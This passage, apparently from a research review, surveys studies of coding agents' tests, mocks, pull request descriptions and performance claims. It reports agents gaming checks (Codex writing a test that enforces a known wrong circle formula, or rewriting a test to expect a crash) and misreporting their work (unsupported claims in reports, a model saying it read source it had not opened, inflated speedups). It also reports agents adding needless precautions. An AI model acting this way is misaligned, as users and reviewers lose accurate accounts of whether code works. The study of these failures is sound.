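When agents' pull requests included test changes, those changes raised average coverage of the added lines from 70.5% to 86.1% in Java and from 24.8% to 34.5% in Python. However, coverage rose in only 35.9% of these Java pull requests and 22.5% of the Python ones. Many of the other Java pull requests already had full coverage. In 74.8% of the other Python pull requests, the new tests did not cover the agent's own changes.

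An untested guard is weak evidence of care because it is easy to write. An agent can put `try` and `except Exception` around any block without knowing what might fail. To test the handler, the agent would have to make the failure happen and decide what the right result is. A test for `branch_sales` would need a damaged file and an assertion that the branch's sales are then 0, and writing that assertion might well make the author wonder whether 0 is right.

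Some useful guards go untested because the failure is hard to stage, such as a full disk or a connection that drops halfway through a payment. Having a test also doesn't prove that a guard is needed. A test could call `discounted(80, 250)` directly and confirm that the result is 80 without showing that any customer could trigger the guard. A test that triggers it through the shop's real checkout page would be much better evidence of need.

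## Do the tests that agents write check anything?

A test can run every line of a function and still pass when the function is wrong. What the test checks depends on its assertion, the line that states the expected result. An agent can write an assertion that looks precise but would pass no matter what the code does.

### How a test passes without checking

In the simplest case, a mock replaces the very function that the test is supposed to check.

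```python
def test_branch_sales():
    shop = Mock()
    shop.branch_sales.return_value = 900
    assert shop.branch_sales("north") == 900
```

The test sets the mock to return 900 and then checks that it returned 900. The real `branch_sales` never runs, so the test would pass even if someone deleted the function. The problem is harder to spot when the mock's value passes through some real code before the assertion.

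A test can also copy the code's logic. The next test includes an order from 31 March, the day that `month_total` wrongly leaves out.

```python
def test_month_total_with_last_day():
    orders = [Order(date=date(2026, 3, 10), amount=40),
              Order(date=date(2026, 3, 31), amount=25)]
    start, end = date(2026, 3, 1), date(2026, 3, 31)
    expected = sum(o.amount for o in orders
                   if start <= o.date < end)
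    assert month_total(orders, start, end) == expected
```

The correct total is 65, but the function returns 40. The test computes its expected value with the same faulty condition, so it also gets 40 and passes. An author who added up the March orders by hand would have written 65 and found the bug.

Other assertions are too weak to tell a right answer from a wrong one. `assert total is not None` accepts any number, and `save_order.assert_called_once()` confirms that the program tried to save an order, but not that it saved the right one. Occasionally, though, a test needs to check the call itself. Leith (2026), in *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker*, defends a test from the web framework Django that counts how often the program opens a file. The original bug came from checking that the file existed and then opening it, which gave another process time to change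 the file between the two steps.

Finally, an agent can write a test that treats whatever the code does now as correct. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?* (Pasternak, Langley et al., 2026) describes Codex writing tests for a geometry library. Codex noted in its reasoning that the library calculated a circle's area as 2πr² instead of πr². It then wrote a test that requires an area of 8π for a circle of radius 2, where the right answer is 4π. Its instructions were to produce a passing set of tests without changing the library, but it could have left that assertion out. Anyone who corrects the formula will now see the test fail and may think the correction is wrong.

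Programmers sometimes deliberately write tests that record how old code behaves before they restructure it, so that they notice if anything changes. This is reasonable as long as nobody assumes the recorded behaviour is correct.

Pasternak and colleagues examined 675 runs in which Codex wrote tests. In 11.1% of them, they found evidence that the final tests recorded a known error as correct, accepted accidental output, or no longer checked what they were meant to check. In one run, Codex wrote a test that expected a specific error about missing inputs. The program crashed with an unrelated arithmetic error instead, so Codex changed the test to expect the crash.

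An agent can also do this without noticing any error. If it misunderstands the task, the same misunderstanding can end up in both the code and the tests. *TDD-Agent* (2026) describes a system that writes code and tests together. Most of the system's failed solutions passed its own tests but not the project's hidden tests.

### Breaking the code on purpose

Mutation testing is one way to find out whether tests check anything. A tool plants small faults, called mutants, in the code, for example by replacing `+` with `-`. A test kills a mutant if it fails when run on the changed code. The kill rate is the share of mutants that the tests kill.

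The test that came with the padded `month_total` would kill a mutant that subtracts each amount instead of adding it, because the total would be −100 instead of 100. It would not kill a mutant that changes `<` to `<=`, because both orders in the test are dated mid-month. Its kill rate on these two mutants is 50%. The mocked `test_branch_sales` would kill no mutants, because it never runs the shop's code.

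Some mutants survive because no test could kill them. In a loop that finds the largest number in a list, changing `if x > largest` to `if x >= largest` never changes the answer. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) notes that such "equivalent mutants" can make results ambiguous, but still recommends mutation testing, especially when the same agent writes the code and the tests.

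Historical-revert testing uses a real change, typically a bug fix, instead of an artificial fault. The researcher takes a commit that changed the program and added a test, confirms that the test passes, then undoes only the program change and runs the test again. It should now fail. Suppose a programmer fixes `month_total` by changing `<` to `<=` and adds the test with the two mid-month orders. That test still passes with the fix undone, so it would not catch the same bug if it came back.

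A kill rate is harder to interpret than the result of a revert. Leith points out that nobody has established how a given kill rate translates into protection against real bugs. Part of the difficulty is that the rate depends on where the mutants fall. One test in Leith's study covered a function with separate branches for uppercase and lowercase text but checked only the uppercase branch. It still killed 57% of the mutants in one procedure and 55% in another. Of the 37 mutants, 35 altered the surrounding code, one altered the uppercase branch, and one altered the lowercase branch.

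Larger test suites also tend to kill more mutants. Leith cites work by Papadakis and colleagues, who compared suites of the same size and found only a weak correlation between kill rates and the detection of real faults. The suites with the highest kill rates still tended to find more faults than others of the same size. A kill rate is therefore more useful for comparing similar suites than as a pass mark for a project or a reward in training.

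Mutation testing also treats the current code as correct. The circle test would kill a mutant that changed 2πr² to 3πr², which would raise its mutation score even though the test enforces the wrong formula. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026), which studied tests written by 11 language models, found that kill rates can indicate how well tests detect real bugs if the code starts out reasonably free of bugs and the aim is to catch mistakes in later changes.

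### Mocks in agents' tests

A test of the shop's checkout page should not charge a real card, so it can use a mock of the bank's service, which also makes the test fast and repeatable. But the mock may not behave like the real service. If the bank changes its response format, a test whose mock uses the old format will keep passing while real payments fail.

Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, examined more than 1.2 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript repositories. They identified agents' commits by author and co-author names. Among commits that added or changed tests, 36% of the agents' commits added mocks, compared with 26% of the others.

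The researchers' program detected mocks by searching new test code for identifiers, such as function and variable names, that contained "mock", "stub", "fake", "spy" or "dummy", and for some standard patching commands. When the researchers checked 100 of the flagged commits by hand, 94 did add mocks. But this method cannot show whether a mock weakens the test. It would count a sensible mock of the bank the same way as the useless mock in `test_branch_sales`.

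Differences between projects account for part of the gap. In repositories with 10 to 49 agent commits, the median share of test commits that added mocks was 27% for agents and 24% for others, a difference the researchers class as negligible. In repositories with at least 50 agent commits, the medians were 36% and 28%, which they class as a small effect.

Agents may also do a different kind of testing work. In *Testing with Coding Agents*, Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) studied 114,134 merged pull requests in Java projects. Compared with other pull requests of the same size in the same project, those with agent involvement were more likely to add tests and less likely to modify or delete existing ones. New tests are more likely to need new mocks than edits to existing tests are, so agents could add mocks more often without preferring them.

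Some agents used mocks because they were instructed to. Home Assistant, a home-automation project, tells agents to mock external services and had one of the highest counts of agent commits with mocks. Browser Use, a tool that lets AI models operate a web browser, tells agents never to mock anything except the language model. Hora and Robbes found only five agent commits with mocks there, three of which mocked the language model.

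### Do the tests help an agent fix a bug?

An agent's tests might help it get its own code right, even if they do little for the project later. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, looked for this effect in 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. An issue counts as solved if the agent's code passes the benchmark's own tests.

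Models that wrote tests more often did not tend to solve more issues. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for 2.4% of the issues and solved 71.8%. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them for 83.6% and solved 74.4%, while Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. These models differ in many other ways, so Chen and colleagues also changed the instructions for four models and compared each with its own earlier runs.

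| Model | New instruction | Issues solved before | Issues solved after | Change in output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write new test files | 359 | 359 | +19.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write new test files | 371 | 366 | −1.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no new test files | 317 | 304 | −43.1% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no new test files | 300 | 291 | −14.0% |

None of the differences in issues solved was statistically significant. GPT-5.2's total stayed the same even though it started writing tests for 93.2% of the issues. It solved 27 issues that it had previously failed and failed 27 that it had previously solved.

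The contents of the files may help explain this. All five models that wrote enough test files to analyse wrote more print statements than assertions. On the issues it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of about 20 print statements and five assertions. Printing a value may help the agent find the bug by showing what the program is doing, but it won't make the test fail if the value is wrong. If such a file stays in the pull request, a reviewer who judges it by its name may assume that it checks the fix.

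These results don't prove that writing tests is useless. Chen and colleagues ran each instruction only once per issue, and their margin of error allows for Kimi K2 Thinking losing up to 6.4 percentage points when it stops writing test files. The models could still run the project's existing tests. The benchmark also grades only the fix, so a test that would catch a later mistake doesn't improve the score.

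### Test count and test quality

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the AI data company Scale AI, grades the tests themselves, using 90 test-writing tasks in real projects. An agent passed a task only if its tests succeeded on the working code and failed when the researchers replaced the relevant code with a stub that did nothing. An AI judge also had to find that the tests covered every mandatory case on a checklist written by experts, and that the agent had described the tests accurately.

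GPT-5.4 in Codex had the best result, 44.4%. Raghavendra and colleagues found that the better models wrote fewer, more precise tests. Many of the failures came from tests that ran the right code but had weak assertions.

One task involved the function that processes incoming mail in paperless-ngx, a document-management program. The stub made this function return 0 immediately. GPT-5.4 tested the function on a mailbox whose messages had already been read, which leaves it nothing to do. The test asserted that the result was 0, that the program had made no calls to change any messages, and that both messages were still in the mailbox. These assertions also hold with the stub in place. The experts' solution used unread messages that the function should mark as read, along with messages it should delete or move, so the stub made those tests fail.

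The test looks careful because it has three exact assertions about a plausible situation. A reviewer has to ask what a broken version of the function would do with the same mailbox to see the problem.

Agents also tended to test what a function should do and leave out what it should not do or should leave unchanged. For a function that deletes old messages, such tests would check that an old message is deleted but not that a new one is kept.

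An agent fails a task if its tests miss a single case on the checklist, so the tests in a failed task may still have checked something. The benchmark also has no results from programmers who attempted the tasks under the same conditions, so we can't tell from the scores whether agents do worse than people.

### Agents' tests compared with people's

Direct comparisons with human-written tests are more favourable to agents. Pasternak and colleagues removed the tests from 240 open-source projects in Python, C++ and Rust and had three agents write new ones. They ran the agents' tests and the original human tests against the same mutants. They also replaced the body of every function with a stub and counted the tests that still passed.

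| | Claude Code (Claude Opus 5) | Cursor (Grok 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Human tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutants killed | 81.8% | 77.6% | 72.4% | 62.5% |
| Tests that still passed with stubs | 13.5% | 12.3% | 8.1% | 10.7% |
| Lines of code covered per test | 2.2 | 3.7 | 11.6 | 8.5 |

All three agents wrote tests that killed more mutants than the human-written tests did. About one in ten human-written tests still passed when the functions they tested did nothing, so people and agents write empty tests at similar rates.

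Part of the agents' lead came from volume. Claude Code typically wrote more than seven times as many tests as people had, and each one covered less code. The lead also shrank in larger projects. In those with 5,000 to 10,000 lines of code, Codex's tests killed 54.6% of mutants and the human tests killed 56.6%. The agents probably also benefited from their instructions, which prohibited tests that assert nothing and called for assertions that would fail if the behaviour changed.

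Leith studied tests that Claude wrote without such instructions. The main source was Extractor, a tool for analysing compiled Apple software. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it over several weeks under Leith's direction, mostly without being told when to write a test. Leith compared samples of these tests with mainly human-written tests from Django and the data-analysis library Pandas.

| | Extractor (Claude) | Django | Pandas |
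|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that failed when the original change was undone | 96.6% | 97.7% | 95.4% |
| Mutants killed in code from the test's own commit | 53.2% | 48.0% | 45.0% |
| Mutants killed in code the test runs | 46.3% | 50.0% | 45.7% |
| Tests with a critical flaw | 2.0% | 1.5% | 0.3% |

On the revert measure, we can be 95% confident that Claude's tests are at most 3.3 percentage points worse than Django's and at most 1.4 points worse than Pandas's. For the last row, AI agents graded the design of each test and a person verified the critical flaws. Only six tests in Extractor, five in Django and one in Pandas had such flaws, which is too few to rank the projects reliably.

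One of Django's five shows that an experienced team can also write a check that never runs. The test was meant to confirm that bad input causes an error and that an outdated option triggers a warning. Python finishes the two checks in an order that lets the error stop the warning check from running, so the test would still pass if someone deleted the warning from Django.

Leith found similar results in two large open-source projects, Quay and AWX, where Claude had written some of the tests. Of the tests written by Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and later models, 3.7% in Quay and 2.9% in AWX had critical flaws. Quay tests written by Claude Opus 4.5 and earlier models had critical flaws more often, in 24 of 233 (10.3%).

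The main comparison uses a single AI-written project, whose developer also ran the study. It covers one programming language and one family of models, and Leith suspects that Claude is especially well trained in Python.

The revert measure can also overrate tests. If a commit introduced a new function, reverting it removes the function, so any test that calls it fails regardless of what it asserts. Leith counts these failures as successes, and they may be more common in a project built from scratch than in Django or Pandas. The graders found seven Extractor tests with weak assertions, and five of them had passed the revert check, three for this reason. Mutation testing avoids this problem because it leaves the function in place, and Claude's tests also did well on it.

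Studies based only on reading the test code also find small differences. In *Beyond Test Presence*, Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026) classed 85.4% of agents' assertions and 88.1% of people's as strong. However, their automatic classifier could not categorize 11.6% of the agents' assertions, compared with 1.5% of people's, and this gap is larger than the gap in strong assertions. The classifier also counts a comparison with an exact value as strong even if the value came from the test's own mock.

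### Why the results can all be true

A test suite can be good even if many of its tests are useless. One failing test is enough to kill a mutant, so adding 13 empty tests to 87 good ones leaves the kill rate unchanged. This is how Claude Code could have both the highest kill rate and the highest share of tests that passed with stubs. But when a reviewer sees only one or two tests in a pull request, they can't count on good tests to make up for an empty one.

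The difficulty of the task also matters. Most of the tests in Leith's study came with a change that an author had just made, and only had to fail if that change was removed. *SWE Atlas* requires an agent to think of every important case to test in existing code. A model could well succeed at the first task almost every time and at the second less than half the time.

The mocking figures are consistent with good revert results because a test can replace the bank with a mock and still check the shop's own calculation. Similarly, a test that did not help an agent fix a bug may still be useful when someone changes the code a year later.

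Models have also changed. The commits in the mocking study and the models Chen and colleagues used date from 2025. Leith found far fewer critical flaws in tests by later Claude models. Newer models still make these mistakes, though. The agent that wrote the wrong circle area into a test was running GPT-5.6 Sol.

Most of the favourable evidence concerns whether tests fail when code changes. A reviewer deciding whether to approve new code also needs to know whether the code is correct, and a test with a perfect kill rate can still have the wrong expected value. The reviewer therefore has to find out where that value came from. For `month_total`, an expected total of 125 is good evidence if the author added up the March orders, but a total of 100 copied from the function's own output is no evidence that the code is correct.

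## What happens when agents answer reviewers' usual objections in advance?

An agent can add a test to answer a reviewer's question in advance. Reviewers also want to know whether a change handles edge cases, breaks other people's code, opens a security hole or slows the program down. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of review comments on agents' pull requests that found concerns about documentation, refactoring, coding style, testing and security. Because reviewers keep raising the same questions, an agent can include a visible answer to each, whether or not the concern applies to the change.

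Agents put some of these answers in the code, such as a compatibility layer that keeps old calls to a function working, and others in the description, such as a checklist, a claim or a measurement. An unnecessary answer in the code creates more work than one in the description, because someone has to maintain it after the merge.

### Answers in code

Suppose someone asks an agent to fix `month_total`, which leaves out orders from the last day of the month. Reviewers often ask whether a fix will break existing callers, and in this example the agent answers before they ask.

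```python
def month_total(orders, start, end, include_end=False):
    total = 0
    for order in orders:
        if (start <= order.date < end
                or (include_end and order.date == end)):
            total += order.amount
    return total
```

The description calls the fix "fully backward compatible", which is true because nothing has changed for existing callers. The shop's program still calls `month_total(orders, start, end)`, so it still has the bug. Changing `<` to `<=` would have fixed it.

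The same option would be good engineering if the shop's accountant had a second program that passed 1 April as the end date for March. Switching to `<=` would make that program include 1 April's orders in March's total. In that case, the agent should keep the old default and set `include_end=True` in the shop's own call. If the pull request names the accountant's program, the reviewer can check that the concern is real.

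Unrequested options are common enough that Wang and colleagues included them in their classification of excess code. Their "overengineered" category covers settings for flexibility the task doesn't require, extra wrappers, and groundwork for future features.

*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) examined 7,660 successful agent runs and used each task's tests to judge which pieces of code were necessary. On average, about 11% of the pieces in an agent's change were unneeded, and these usually altered the program's behaviour. Human developers also left unneeded code, and on SWE-bench Verified they left more than 11 of the 18 models did. The figures don't measure how much of this code addressed a likely objection, and tests that never use an old interface may not reveal the need for a compatibility layer.

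### Answers in the description

An agent can write "no performance impact" in the description of any change. The description would be more useful if the agent wrote that totalling 10,000 orders takes three milliseconds both before and after the change, and included the command that measures it. The reviewer could then repeat the measurement, or object that 10,000 orders is too small a test because the shop has two million.

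Guides for programmers encourage some of these answers. Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli (2026), in *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description*, found eight recommended elements in 22 of these guides. They used a language model to check the descriptions of 80,000 pull requests from 156 projects for six of the elements, and compared the results with reviewers' decisions.

The table shows odds ratios for merging, adjusted for factors such as change size and contributor experience. An odds ratio above 1 means that pull requests with the element were more likely to be merged. If a pull request would otherwise have an 80% chance of being merged, an odds ratio of 1.72 corresponds to a chance of about 87%.

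| Element of the description | Odds ratio for merging | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Type of feedback wanted | 1.72 | Yes |
| Explanation of the code changes | 1.21 | Yes |
| Link to a related issue | 1.09 | No |
| Purpose of the change | 1.01 | No |
| Explanation of the tests | 1.01 | No |
| Suggested order for reading the files | 0.35 | No |

Explaining the tests, which answers a common objection, made no detectable difference. Asking the reviewer for a particular kind of feedback had the strongest association, even though the developers whom Pirouzkhah and colleagues surveyed rarely considered it important. Pull requests that asked for such feedback also drew more comments and took longer to close, so the request may have started a substantive discussion. The data come from a 2019 archive, so they describe people's pull requests before coding agents existed.

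*How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests from five products. OpenAI's Codex used the most headings and lists relative to the length of its descriptions. It also had the highest merge rate, 82.6%, and the shortest median time to a decision, 0.02 hours, or little more than a minute. That is hardly enough time for a good layout to persuade a reviewer. Watanabe and colleagues note that the faster decisions may reflect simpler changes or better code.

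### Do descriptions match the code?

A description can also claim work that the agent never did. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, looked for mismatches between description and code in 23,247 pull requests by five agents. Their score combined three checks: whether the description's length suited the size of the change, whether the kinds of file it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording fitted the type of task. By this measure, 406 pull requests (1.7%) had a serious mismatch.

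The researchers also classified 432 partial or complete mismatches by hand. The most common problem, at 45.4%, was that the description claimed changes that weren't in the code. Another 22.0% of the descriptions left out significant changes, and 18.8% contained placeholder or generic text.

Projects accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with serious mismatches and 80.0% of the others. Accepted pull requests with serious mismatches took an average of 55.8 hours to merge, compared with 16.0 hours for other accepted pull requests. However, GitHub Copilot wrote 234 of the 406 pull requests with serious mismatches, and projects accepted only 3.4% of those 234. For the other four agents combined, projects accepted about 62% of pull requests with serious mismatches and 82% of those without. The association remained when Gong and colleagues adjusted for the agent, the type of task and the size of the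 change.

Some of the mismatches may come from abandoned jobs rather than false reassurance. The researchers advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to watch for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". Reviewers would reject an empty change even if its description were honest.

Two other studies found that agents' descriptions mostly fit their code. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared descriptions with diffs in 24,014 merged pull requests by agents and 5,081 by people. On one measure of similarity in meaning, agents averaged 0.936 and people 0.929. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) found that agents' commit messages matched the code better than people's did (0.72 against 0.68), but agents were slightly worse at summarising those commits in the pull request description (0.86 against 0.88).

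These results are consistent with a 1.7% mismatch rate, but none of the three studies tested whether the claims were true. A similarity score mostly shows whether two texts are about the same thing. "Now includes orders from the last day" would probably score as a good match for the `include_end` version of `month_total`, even though the shop's totals are still wrong. Gong and colleagues' score also can't test a claim like "thread-safe", and it found only 54.8% of the clear mismatches in a human-labelled sample.

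Checking individual claims against a record of the agent's work gives a much higher figure. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports that agents gave their users and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.2%). The reports came from conversations rather than pull request descriptions and contained nearly six checkable claims each on average.

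Yang and colleagues separately studied 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Of these, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved, often when the agent had made real edits and tests had passed. In one case, an agent rebuilt a plugin and tested its start-up with a mock of the program it plugs into. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent reported that the program should "start normally". When the user tried it, the program hung.

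Security questions can get the same kind of answer. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a security audit in which Claude Fable 5 told the user it had read the full source code. The model had opened 41 of 100 files and missed all four defects the researchers had planted.

Even people can struggle to agree on whether a pull request contains the right evidence. Dautovi and Wu (2026), in *VeeReview*, tried to check for that evidence with a language model and fixed rules. When two people labelled 25 pull requests as a reference, they agreed only slightly more often than chance. The tool matched their final labels in 4% to 60% of cases, depending on the kind of evidence, below the 80% the researchers had required in advance.

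### "Did you measure it?"

The obvious question about a change meant to make a program faster is whether anyone measured the difference. Ordinary tests don't show a speedup because they check the program's results, which should be the same before and after the change.

In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,262 performance fixes that six agents submitted to 582 GitHub projects up to October 2025. Of the 1,105 that had closed, 57% were merged. Reviewers asked for a measurement in the discussion of only 3% of the 480 rejected fixes, and they stated no reason for rejecting 61% of them.

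In one pull request, Copilot added a cache, a store of ready-made results, to a graphics project for the game *Skyrim*. When a reviewer asked what this would save in practice, Copilot conceded that the gains were "much smaller than initially described". The project closed the pull request.

Only 11% of the fixes came with a performance test or benchmark, and these varied greatly in value. In the scheduling program Cal.com, the agent Devin reported cutting a calculation from about six seconds to 70 milliseconds, and it added a test that fails if the calculation takes two seconds or more. The test would catch a return to the old code but miss a change that lost most of the speedup.

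Copilot added a similar-looking test to the build tool Rsbuild, with a limit of 100 milliseconds for processing 100 file paths. The old code took about 41 microseconds, so the test would have passed even if the code had become 2,000 times slower.

Another Copilot fix shows that the answers in code and tests can support each other without addressing the real concern. GitButler, a program for managing code changes, looked up the user's name and email for every branch on the screen. Copilot wrote a new service to cache them and a test that used a mock to confirm that two requests caused only one lookup. The maintainer closed the pull request within 90 minutes because the program already had a caching system.

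### Running the fixes again

Qi and colleagues sampled 30 rejected fixes whose descriptions reported a measurement, and could run 23 of them. An AI agent ran the old and new code three times each on the same workload. They counted a claim as confirmed if the measured improvement was at least half the claimed one, so a fix described as making code three times as fast had to make it at least twice as fast. If the description gave no number, the new code had to be at least 1.2 times as fast.

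Six claims held, four held partly, and 13 failed. Among the 13 failures, six fixes made the program slower, five made no measurable difference, one crashed, and one did not contain the promised change. One of the fixes that made no difference was for a project called softmaple. Its description explained a new way of splitting up the program's files, but the code did not include it, and the built program was identical to the old one.

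The researchers tested 30 merged fixes more thoroughly, with 12 runs of each version at three workload sizes. To count as successful, a fix had to make the code run at least 5% faster or use at least 5% less memory at the largest size, by a statistically significant margin, and reach any figure claimed for it. Eighteen did so, three improved performance but fell short of the claimed figure, and nine showed no significant gain or made performance worse.

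Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behaviour on inputs that their tests didn't cover, without mentioning it in the description. One fix to a Java library replaced a step-by-step search with a faster one that works only on sorted data. The new search was 4.8 times as fast on 600 entries but could miss an entry if someone had added the entries in descending order. Another fix, to a system that limits how often each client can make requests, let a blocked client through once more than 1,024 clients were active.

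The fixes' own tests passed on the old code in 17 of the 28 cases where they could run. A test meant to check that results stay the same should pass on the old code, but it doesn't show that the fix made the code faster. Only two of the 30 fixes had tests that failed on the old code for a performance reason.

Comparing 18 of 30 with 6 of 23 doesn't show that maintainers can pick out the fixes that work, because the two groups had different selection rules, measurements and standards of success, and only ten of the merged fixes included a numerical claim. For 16 of the 23 rejected fixes, the AI agent running the experiment had to invent a workload, which may not resemble real use. The researchers chose merged fixes that were easy to build and run in isolation. Such fixes tend to be small, with gains that vanish easily, so their failure rate may be higher than that of merged fixes in general.

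### What acceptance followed

Evidence attached to a fix had no detectable link with acceptance. Projects accepted 51% of fixes with a performance test or benchmark, 54% of those with only functional tests and 58% of those with no test changes. Rejected fixes included measurements slightly more often (20%) than merged ones (15%), but this difference was not significant after adjusting for the agent and other factors.

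The agent's record in the project was a much better guide.

| The agent's earlier pull requests in the project | Fixes accepted |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Some, but none merged | 31% |
| 1–4 merged | 51% |
| 5–19 merged | 58% |
| 20 or more merged | 70% |

Acceptance also varied with the share of earlier agent pull requests a project had merged. It was 33% in projects where that share was at most 40%, and 84% in projects where it was over 90%.

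Part of this pattern comes from people approving their own agents' work, though a good record might also be a sensible reason for trust. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests from the user's own account, and that user merged 81% to 95% of those that were accepted, depending on the agent. The owner of the audio library wavesurfer.js merged a Codex fix four minutes after opening it. The fix was supposed to save calculated data for reuse, but a value it relied on was never set, so the program kept repeating the calculation.

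Within each of the three largest agents, description length did not differ significantly between merged and rejected fixes. Across all agents, rejected fixes had longer descriptions, with a median of 271 words compared with 97 for merged ones. This gap probably reflects differences between agents, since Codex typically wrote about 40 words and Copilot nearly 400, and projects accepted Codex's fixes more often.

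Removing more old code was the only feature of the fixes themselves that was consistently associated with acceptance. Deletions made up 26% of the changed lines in merged fixes and 15% in rejected ones, and the difference held among fixes by the same agent and among fixes in the same project. Qi and colleagues also used a language model to compare 40 pairs of fixes, each pairing a merged fix with a rejected one by the same agent in the same project. The model rated the rejected fix as adding more machinery, such as caches and options, in 25 pairs, and the merged fix in nine. The model may have seen some of these pull requests in training, and some merged fixes may have become simpler during review. Still, the result gives no sign that adding such machinery helped agents win approval.

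These are associations, and a project with a poor opinion of an agent may have good reasons for it. In at least one case, though, the same change had a different outcome when a human proposed it. Devin proposed deleting two lines from crewAI, a toolkit for building AI agents. Nobody approved the change, and Devin closed it after eight days. Four weeks later, a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines, and another contributor approved it within seven minutes.

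## Do these traits win approval from human reviewers?

Experienced developers mark down precautions that they can see are needless. It is less clear whether such traits win over a reviewer who doesn't yet know if the code is right. Little of the evidence directly tests whether polished code gets an easier review, though many practitioners believe it does.

Experiments and blind ratings provide the strongest evidence because the researchers control what the reviewers see. Records of real reviews show what people do in ordinary conditions, but seldom why they do it. Surveys and forum posts show what reviewers believe they do.

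### Blind ratings of needless precautions

Luo and colleagues had 20 developers rate 800 runs from *ParanoiaEval*, their benchmark of needless precautions. The developers all had at least five years of professional experience and regularly used coding agents. In every run the agent had completed its task, and in half of them it had also taken a needless precaution. Two developers rated each run without knowing which model had done the work or whether the AI judge had found a violation.

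| Runs | Average satisfaction (out of 5) | Would accept the output as is |
|---|---|---|
| No needless precaution | 3.85 | 78% |
| Any needless precaution | 2.58 | 38% |
| Minor precaution only | 3.05 | 52% |
| Clear precaution | 2.20 | 27% |

A precaution counted as minor if it was a small local addition or one lightweight extra check, and as clear if it made the job noticeably bigger, for example by adding a fallback, a new file or a guard several lines long.

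Redundant guards mostly fall in the group of tasks where the failure they guard against could not happen. In that group, the average score fell from 3.82 to 2.72 and acceptance from 78% to 45%, the smallest drop of the four groups. Developers were harshest when an agent did more checking than the user had asked for, accepting only 28% of those runs. Much of that checking adds no code, so they were objecting to more than clutter in the diff.

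The researchers removed much of the uncertainty reviewers normally face by telling the developers that every task had been completed correctly and showing them the fact that made the precaution unnecessary. The rating scale also mentioned maintenance burden and wasted time, which probably drew attention to the downsides of extra work.

A reviewer of the shop's `discounted` function would have to look up the possible discounts to learn that its range check is redundant. Luo and colleagues' raters could see the equivalent fact without looking it up.

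The ratings also compare different runs rather than the same code with and without a precaution. The researchers drew both kinds of run from the same tasks where they could, but an agent that adds needless checks may also write worse code in other ways.

### Experiments that change the code under review

Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed code revision. According to a summary by Rahman and colleagues, the researchers varied the complexity of the code and whether a label credited the revision to a person or an AI system. The label had no statistically supported effect, but greater complexity made developers more likely to accept incorrect revisions.

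This result matters for redundant checks because each extra `if` or `try` adds a path through the program, and the number of paths is a common measure of complexity. If the padding around `month_total` has the same effect, the function's bug will get past more reviewers. But the padding could do this by making the bug harder to find, without impressing anyone. The result applies less to comments, which add no paths.

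Li and colleagues' experiment changed only the comments, but it measured how much of the AI's code people borrowed, not whether they would approve it.

### Do pull requests with tests get merged more often?

If visible tests made reviewers more likely to approve code, projects might merge pull requests with tests more often. Several teams have looked for such patterns in AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests by AI agents on GitHub.

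*When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) analysed 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents. Projects had merged 71.5% of them. After adjusting for the agent, the size of the change and the course of the review, the study found no significant association between adding tests and merging. Larger changes were less likely to be merged. Receiving at least one review had the strongest association with merging.

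Adjusting for reviews could hide part of the effect of tests on merging. For example, tests might make a maintainer more willing to look at a pull request, which the maintainer then merges after a useful discussion. The tests' contribution would appear in the statistical model as an effect of the review.

Nachuma and Zibran also read 60 pull requests, half of them merged. All 30 merged requests succeeded mainly because reviewers gave concrete feedback and the agent acted on it. The other 30 failed most often because of disagreement about the design (ten) or an incomplete solution (seven). An extra comment or test would probably not solve either problem.

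In a subset of the same data, pull requests with tests were less likely to be merged. Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, studied 675 security-related pull requests and found an odds ratio of 0.51 for being merged among those that changed test files. If a pull request without tests had a 60% chance of being merged, an otherwise similar one with tests would have about a 43% chance. Those with tests also took longer to review.

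Rabbi and colleagues suggest that agents' tests may be too noisy or unconvincing to reassure a reviewer. But they also list missing tests among the reasons projects rejected these pull requests. Reviewers who ask for tests are unlikely to penalise agents for writing them, so part of the association probably has another cause.

### Why merge records are hard to interpret

One possible cause is that Rabbi and colleagues' model doesn't account for which agent wrote the pull request. Their figures on commit messages show how much this can matter. They counted a message as high quality if it explained what changed and why, and they recorded whether the project accepted its pull request.

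| Agent | High-quality messages | Acceptance with high-quality messages | Acceptance with other messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 69.4% | 59.6% | 60.2% |
| Copilot | 71.5% | 45.6% | 48.1% |
| Cursor | 67.9% | 47.4% | 44.4% |
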